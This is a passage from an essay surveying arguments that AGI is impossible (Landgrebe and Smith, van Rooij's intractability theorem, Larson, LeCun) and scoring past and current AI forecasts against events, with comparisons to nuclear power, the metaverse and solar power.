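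They illustrate the idea with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win followed by a loss multiplies one player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds a player typically loses about 5% a round. If every player starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, because a few players would be enormously rich, while the typical player would have 52 cents.

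The argument applies to machine learning because developers adjust a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples. They can count on similar results with new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of situation in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never offers such a fixed mixture, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results on new cases.

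They are right about the guarantee, but people also act sensibly without one. A process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to handle. If players in Peters's gamble stake only a quarter of their wealth each round, a win multiplies it by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. One win and one loss therefore multiply wealth by 1.0125, so the typical player's wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. A very short program can follow this rule. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. If so, their argument depends on how complicated the world is, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that general machine intelligence is impossible.

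In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) said that a machine can only partly emulate the human mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. Their comparison suggests how a machine might succeed anyway, because weather forecasts are very useful and machines can learn to make them from past data. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on records from 1979 to 2017, and it then beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. GraphCast only has to predict the atmosphere well enough for the purpose, not reproduce it, and a system that does paid work likewise doesn't need to reproduce a brain.

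Some defenders of AGI claim more than they need to. Some cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that this doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. Others say that the brain is a physical system and that a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, which AI companies aren't trying to do.

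Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation. So they accept that the brain, a physical object, can do this without being given a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. They need a further reason why people can't build another object that does it. Their reason is that computers can only run models, and that models of complex systems are always partial. But people's knowledge of the world is also partial, and they can still respond suitably to new situations.

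AI's achievements since 2019 cast doubt on the first premise. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a short chat is much easier than a long relationship. In October 2026 they also predicted that machines would be unable to handle sequences of text absent from their training material. A month later, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof, which nobody had written before. A human mathematician took part, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

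If they call all such successes partial emulation, they can keep their argument, but it then has little bearing on AI's effects on society. They accept in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Such machines could change an economy a great deal.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most technical argument, which is that nobody could create a human-like machine through machine learning in any realistic amount of time. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so it doesn't claim that such a machine is impossible in principle.

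They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with advantages that no real company has. She can collect as many perfectly recorded examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program, small enough for her computer's memory, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

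Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things people might do in it, B is the set of all available behaviours, and n measures how complex the situations are. If people might do two of ten possible things, a program that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program must beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

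The "Ingenia Theorem" states that this problem is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one whose steps grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, needs about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution.

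The proof works by contradiction. Computer scientists had already shown that no fast method can solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives examples that each pair an input with a 0 or a 1, and is told that either a short, fast program predicts the answer every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case holds, and repeated failure would point to the second. She would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so her learning method can't exist.

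Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it properly. They say the same of AI versions of coherent parts of the mind, such as language or reasoning, and they reject the claim that AGI is inevitable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and the claim about people. The informal description has Dr Ingenia learning from human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any distribution of examples that a computer could generate quickly, including ones that resemble nothing people do. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players choose among legal moves, for example, and English speakers rarely produce random letters. A method could use that structure to learn human behaviour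 even if it failed on arbitrary data.

He showed that every step of the proof still goes through if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that machines can't learn to classify ImageNet, though they have done so since 2012. It would also show that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. So the theorem shows that some distributions are too hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

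An older theorem illustrates the same gap. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showing that finding weights for a network with just two hidden units and one output is, in the worst case, as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because the examples they use aren't the worst case.

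Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound, since Dr Ingenia's task is easier than any real engineer's. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways, such as the quality of the data, but much harder in another, by requiring her method to work on arbitrary distributions. He also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out some procedures that are very hard to learn from examples, such as encrypting a message, and perhaps these make human behaviour as a whole intractable to learn. But such a procedure may become easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps or a program that does the same job. A successful repair would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would have to deal with learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that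 nobody has proved AGI unachievable, not that it is achievable.

Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against treating AI systems as substitutes for people. They argue that companies build these systems in months or years, far too little time to find one with humans' general abilities. The argument still holds only if human behaviour is among the hard cases.

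The theorem concerns how the work grows as situations become more complex, so no single machine could contradict it. The claim about decoys is easier to compare with what AI has done. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and writing is human behaviour. The "digital twins" discussed earlier were poor imitations of particular people, which supports the warning to psychologists. But a program that finds proofs or designs drugs doesn't need to behave like a person. Developers can reward it when its proof passes a checker, however strange its method, so even a repaired theorem might not limit how much such programs could change the world.

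### Larson and the problem of abduction

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that existing methods won't lead to AGI. He draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided inference into three types. Deduction works out what must follow from a rule, induction generalises from examples, and abduction guesses what would explain a surprising fact. Someone who sees a wet street may infer that it has rained, but on a hot, cloudless day she may look for a burst pipe or children with a hose. Larson argues that general intelligence requires abduction, that older AI programs worked by deduction and newer ones by induction, and that nobody can produce abduction from those two.

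The myth in Larson's title is the belief that AGI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the way to it. His argument doesn't prove that machines can't think. Mind Matters (2021), in a favourable review, stressed that he had come to the subject with an open mind about whether AGI was possible.

Larson's argument is vulnerable where it infers what a system can do from how it learns. A model trained by induction on millions of written explanations might learn to produce good explanations itself. Larson cited puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what is too big. When the book appeared, language models already solved about 90% of a standard set of these puzzles, though researchers suspected that they sometimes relied on word associations.

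Producing new explanations is a harder test. In 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's "AI co-scientist" how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its top suggestion, that the DNA uses the tails of several different viruses, matched what his team had found in experiments but not yet published. The system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the answer, so this was a smaller inference than it first seemed. But it was still an inference to an explanation, so Larson's defenders need to specify what further kind of abduction machines lack.

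If they can, the gap would matter for transformative effects as well as for human likeness, because science depends on new explanations. But it would matter less where people supply the hypothesis and a machine does the rest.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors compound, because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance.

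The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. If no error could be corrected, a proof as long as the Riemann one would be out of reach. People also make mistakes in long calculations, then notice and fix them. Current models are trained to check and revise their work, and they can use outside tools to find errors.

LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to reason and talk. In 2022 LeCun also said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things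 down, but chatbots were soon answering that question correctly. Answering it in words is still much easier than clearing a table, and LeCun's challenge about household robots supports his view better.

He thinks human-level machines are possible. After leaving Meta he founded a company to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions in a simplified representation of the world, and he expects this approach to succeed where language models fail. Critics who quote him to show that AGI is a fantasy are using his argument against language models to support a conclusion he rejects.

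Companies now also train language models by trial and error, on images as well as text, and connect them to software tools. If such a hybrid eventually matched people, LeCun could fairly say that a language model alone had not done it. His objection bears most directly on when machines will do physical work, which makes up much of the economy. It gives less reason to expect failure in mathematics or programming, where a machine can work with symbols and test its own results.

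## How have past predictions about AI turned out?

Enough time has passed to check the early predictions about AI. The same standard has to apply to optimists and sceptics, so a sceptic's prediction counts as wrong if a machine has since done what the sceptic ruled out.

### The optimists' dates

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw finished the Logic Theorist, a program that went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Encouraged by this, Simon and Newell published four predictions for the next ten years in 1958. Simon added a much broader one in 1965. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it.

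Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year, roughly $400 million plan to build computers that could reason and converse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), lists 20 dates that executives had given by 2017 for self-driving cars.

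| Prediction | Deadline | Result at the deadline | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Miss | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1968 | Miss | A program settled the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996; Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
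| Simon and Newell: a computer writes music that critics value | 1968 | Miss | By the 1990s David Cope's program wrote convincing imitations of Bach |
| Simon and Newell: most theories in psychology take the form of programs | 1968 | Miss | Still untrue |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Miss | Still untrue |
| Minsky (disputed): a machine has average human general intelligence | 1978 | Miss | Depends on the definition |
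| Fifth Generation: computers converse, translate and reason | 1992 | Experimental parallel computers, but no free conversation | Chatbots managed it from 2022 by another method |
| Hinton: deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Good at many scans, but hospitals still need radiologists | |
| Executives: various kinds of self-driving car | 18 dates up to 2025 | Brooks counted no hits | |
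| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Miss | Tesla began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each |

Most of these people were wrong more about when AI would gain an ability than about whether it would. Simon and Newell's prediction about chess came true 29 years late, and the Fifth Generation planners' prediction about conversation came true about 30 years late. The planners had also expected to use programmed logic, while the chatbots that eventually succeeded learned from text.

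Hinton made a different mistake by drawing a conclusion about a whole job from one of its tasks. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, even though it used AI widely. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing.

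### The AI winters

When promised results didn't come, funders lost patience. Historians call the two worst of these periods AI winters. The first began in the 1970s. Its best-known document is a report that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, and published in 1973.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as programs for reading printed characters or controlling machinery, and of using computers to study the brain. The third part, work on general-purpose robots and problem-solving, was supposed to join the other two into a single science. He thought it had failed and that the other two would do better as branches of engineering and biology.

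His main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with each extra step, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so the next ten moves, five by each side, can be played in 35¹⁰ ways, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and would have needed about 160 days to examine them all.

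The combinatorial explosion is real, but programs can often avoid most of it. A method known in Lighthill's day lets a chess program stop examining a line of play once it finds a reply that makes that line worse than an alternative. In the best case this leaves about 105 million positions, which Deep Blue could examine in half a second. Lighthill was right that the general problem-solvers of his time worked only on toy examples. He was less right about the future of research linking engineering to the study of the brain, which neural networks partly came from. Hinton was then starting a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh, the university that the report hurt most.

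The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs built from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers collected from specialists. Some saved money, such as the one Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computers. But their owners had to keep rewriting the rules, and the programs failed badly on cases nobody had foreseen. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary ones could run the same software more cheaply, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending soon afterwards.

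The two AI winters are good evidence that AI researchers have oversold their methods, and that investors can lose money on a technology that later works. Researchers later met several of their original goals with methods that had been unfashionable during the boom, so the winters don't show that the goals were out of reach.

### The sceptics' record

Hubert Dreyfus wrote the first long critique of AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He noticed that work on games, translation, problem-solving and pattern recognition kept starting with quick success and then slowing down. He thought this was because people can see what matters in a situation without working through rules, and programs couldn't. He also wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and described one that had lost to a ten-year-old.

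Two years later Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and predicted nothing. He was right about the wording, but he had also argued that good players home in on promising positions instead of examining alternatives one by one. Readers could reasonably infer that a machine would have to do the same, whereas Deep Blue won mostly by examining alternatives. However, Dreyfus judged the prospects of rule-based AI far better than Simon did. Expert systems failed on unforeseen cases, which was the sort of trouble Dreyfus had described.

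In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the best program of the time. Other predictions were much too pessimistic about AI. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19 years.

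In March 2024 Gary Marcus predicted that the year would bring several models at the level of GPT-4 but no major advance beyond it, along with price wars, modest profits and no reliable cure for made-up answers. These predictions held up well. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, despite Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up of graded forecasts, judged Musk's claim "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to grade.

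Marcus did worse at predicting progress in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt forecast the sort of progress that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Riemann proof came 16 months later.

Gary Marcus's biggest open bet is with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. At those odds, Marcus comes out ahead on average if the chance that AI falls short is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. He therefore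 needed much less confidence to take this bet than he would have needed for an even-money one.

### The AI effect

Both sides can explain away a failed prediction. Sceptics can invoke the "AI effect", by which a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described the habit in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

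Sometimes the change of mind is reasonable, as it was for many people after Deep Blue's win. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation. It is less reasonable for a sceptic to keep choosing a new test only after a machine has passed the old one.

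Promoters can do the reverse and lower the standard until something meets it. Brooks complains that "self-driving" once meant a privately owned car that needed no human help, and now means a taxi that can call on people in a control room. Writing the test down in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did, makes it harder to shift the standard in either direction.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel on 1 January 2018. He promised to score them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In his eighth annual review, he concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic.

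Brooks's record is best on machines that have to work in the physical world. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leader, operated in five at the end of 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. He also predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a follow-up from mid-2026, he counted both predictions as correct before the deadline because he saw no way for either development to happen in the time left.

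His clearest trouble is with his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like one, eight years ahead of his date. He scores the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than a miss because remote staff advise the cars. The cars do sometimes depend on that advice. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. But the staff don't steer, and passengers ride with nobody at the wheel. An outside judge would probably have scored the prediction as at least half a miss.

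Brooks also grades himself generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from research already published. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the thing would be. But language models are deep learning systems, as his review explains. He had also expected the press to be writing by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over.

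The format also has a weakness, because someone who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every event would have a perfect score until one of them happened. Brooks took more risk, and he marks himself down for expecting a talking assistant with a long memory by 2025. He also warns against assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. His results support this warning, since software research surprised him but he was mostly right about how slowly robots would spread.

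### What studies of forecasters have found

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the embarrassing ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 257 predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

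AI Impacts later corrected errors in this collection and compared groups within it. People working specifically on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to say so publicly, so the public record makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

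In recent years forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, and in 2026 it concluded from benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

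Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in 2025, scored its forecasts and his own. He had guessed that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His guess was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 40% a year before the deadline and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

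The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Their estimate was about 28 years too late, while Simon and Newell's chess prediction had been too early by almost exactly the same amount.

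Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress is also convenient for him, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress that year, though not by enough to change their views much. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. He also found company leaders only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The table of robotaxi dates suggests greater overoptimism, but Todd's review covers only 18 months and mostly software.

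Forecasters who underestimate AI's benchmark scores don't necessarily have to predict an earlier date for AGI. As Epoch points out, some people expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, even if scores rise fast.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent forecast. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The date in the title reflected the view of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, rather than an average of all the authors' views. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028.

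The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of change in the project's own scenario with what happened. Across the scenario's quantitative predictions, progress was about 0.65 times as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

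The single figure depends on some choices. The authors averaged over categories, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 0.75. Progress in coding ability was 0.66 of the predicted pace on their published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 on the corrected one. AI's contribution to research speed scored only 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. The authors also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but such judgments leave more room for leniency than numerical comparisons do.

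At 65% of the scenario's speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By October 2026 Todd was citing a later estimate that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the speed of progress, but its error was much smaller than that of most forecasters, who underestimated growth in benchmark scores and revenue. Nobody can yet check its most important claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within months.

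Kokotajlo's later forecasts can also be checked for deep hype, in which the promised date is postponed as it gets close. In early 2026 he expected AI to fully automate coding in 2029. By April he had moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November he moved his expectations forward again. His dates have moved in both directions, whereas Musk's dates for AGI have only moved later.

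### The forecasts of late 2026

Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be scored, compares the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines AGI, with the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Benaich's report graded its own previous ten predictions, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

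The most aggressive forecast that defines its terms comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). It counts AI as a superhuman researcher once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company will ever face that choice, so anyone judging the forecast would have to guess what a company would do.

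| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost (Lee) | Median 2050 | Assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
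| Metaculus, July 2026, "general AI" | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on tests of knowledge and coding | Median October 2032 | |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and masters an old video game | Median August 2028 | |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
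| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | |

The wording of a question can change these dates by decades. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the median for every task. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the researchers' answers can't all be well thought out. The institute's date is also harder to trust because its panel underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. But the same forecasters were right that AI would affect the economy slowly, and their definition is closer to paid work than to an exam.

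The forecasts for 2027 rest heavily on METR's estimate of 5 November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. Several of their simpler calculations then gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

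Others were less sure. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called fears of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who worry about extinction, and described a small community in which many of the leading voices know one another. Many of these forecasters were also reacting to the same report, so their warnings aren't independent.

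METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.2 times, within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. There would then be little reason to change any forecast dates. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report as commercially sensitive, so outside forecasters can't tell which end of METR's range is more likely.

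## How often do heavily promoted technologies fall short?

Forecasts about AI cover a single field, while other technologies offer a much longer record, which both sides of the AI debate cite. Critics point to nuclear power or the metaverse, and enthusiasts point to experts who called something impossible shortly before it happened. Individual cases can explain why a promise failed or came true, but finding out how often each happens requires counting many cases.

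### Nuclear power and the metaverse

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know of famines only from history and to live far longer than their parents (*Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, Today in Science History).

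Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" was never an official forecast, though people still quote it as the nuclear industry's broken promise. Wellock notes in *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that Strauss told his audience he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body shouldn't indulge in predictions. Wellock doubts that many people took Strauss seriously.

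The official forecasts are a fairer test, and they were far too high. Around 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had about 350. The technology worked. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, points to decades of safe operation at more than 100 American power stations, but accepts that electricity has not become as cheap as promised. Uranium fuel is cheap, but customers also have to pay for the reactors, which are expensive to build. The two newest reactors in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion.

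The metaverse failed because too few people used it. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after a planned network of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Mark Zuckerberg hoped that a billion people would use it within a decade. A few months later the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day there. In late 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that Meta's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 visitors a month. The division that built it lost about $58 billion between 2021 and 2024.

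Zuckerberg's deadline hasn't passed yet, but Gartner's forecast was far off. The headsets worked, but most people didn't want to spend their days in them. The economist John Kay (1998) described the same kind of failure in *the future is not what it used to be*, which looked back at forecasts from the 1960s. Automated department stores were technically feasible by the 1990s, he wrote, but nobody wanted them.

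### Rutherford's "moonshine" and the spread of solar power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that experiments had shown that hopes of getting useful energy from the atom were "moonshine" (*Splitting of the Atom*, Otago Daily Times, 1933). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech the next day. According to Adams's *Anniversary* (2013), he thought of a way to get that energy that afternoon at a London street corner.

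Szilard's idea was a chain reaction. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. He did not know which element would behave this way, and for more than five years he was the only person concentrating on the problem, according to the historian Spencer Weart. In the winter of 1938–39, chemists and physicists discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. When a colleague asked the physicist Enrico Fermi about chain reactions, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then put the chance of one at 10%. In December 1942 Fermi ran the first reactor, in Chicago.

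Rutherford was right in his 1933 speech that firing protons at atoms would use more energy than it produced. Most of the protons miss, and the few that hit don't release enough energy to make up for the rest. His mistake was to conclude that no other method could work. But nobody had a working method in 1933, and a scientist who believed every proposal that lacked one would usually be wrong.

People who warn about AI are fond of this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, uses Fermi's 10% to show that a "remote possibility" may deserve attention. The story doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was bad, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

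Official forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for years. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Year after year, the agency's scenarios showed growth levelling off when it was speeding up. The agency has said that its scenarios work out the consequences of existing policies and are not forecasts, but governments and investors still used them as forecasts.

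Falling panel prices explain much of the difference between solar and nuclear power. The price has dropped by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total number of panels ever made, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Manufacturers make panels by the million and learn from every batch. Builders have put up only a few hundred large reactors, often to different designs, and later American reactors tended to cost more than earlier ones.

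### Studies that score whole lists of forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the forecasts on a five-point scale, from remarkable and correct to badly misguided. About 45 of the 100 had an average grade in the top two categories, which Albright counted as accurate.

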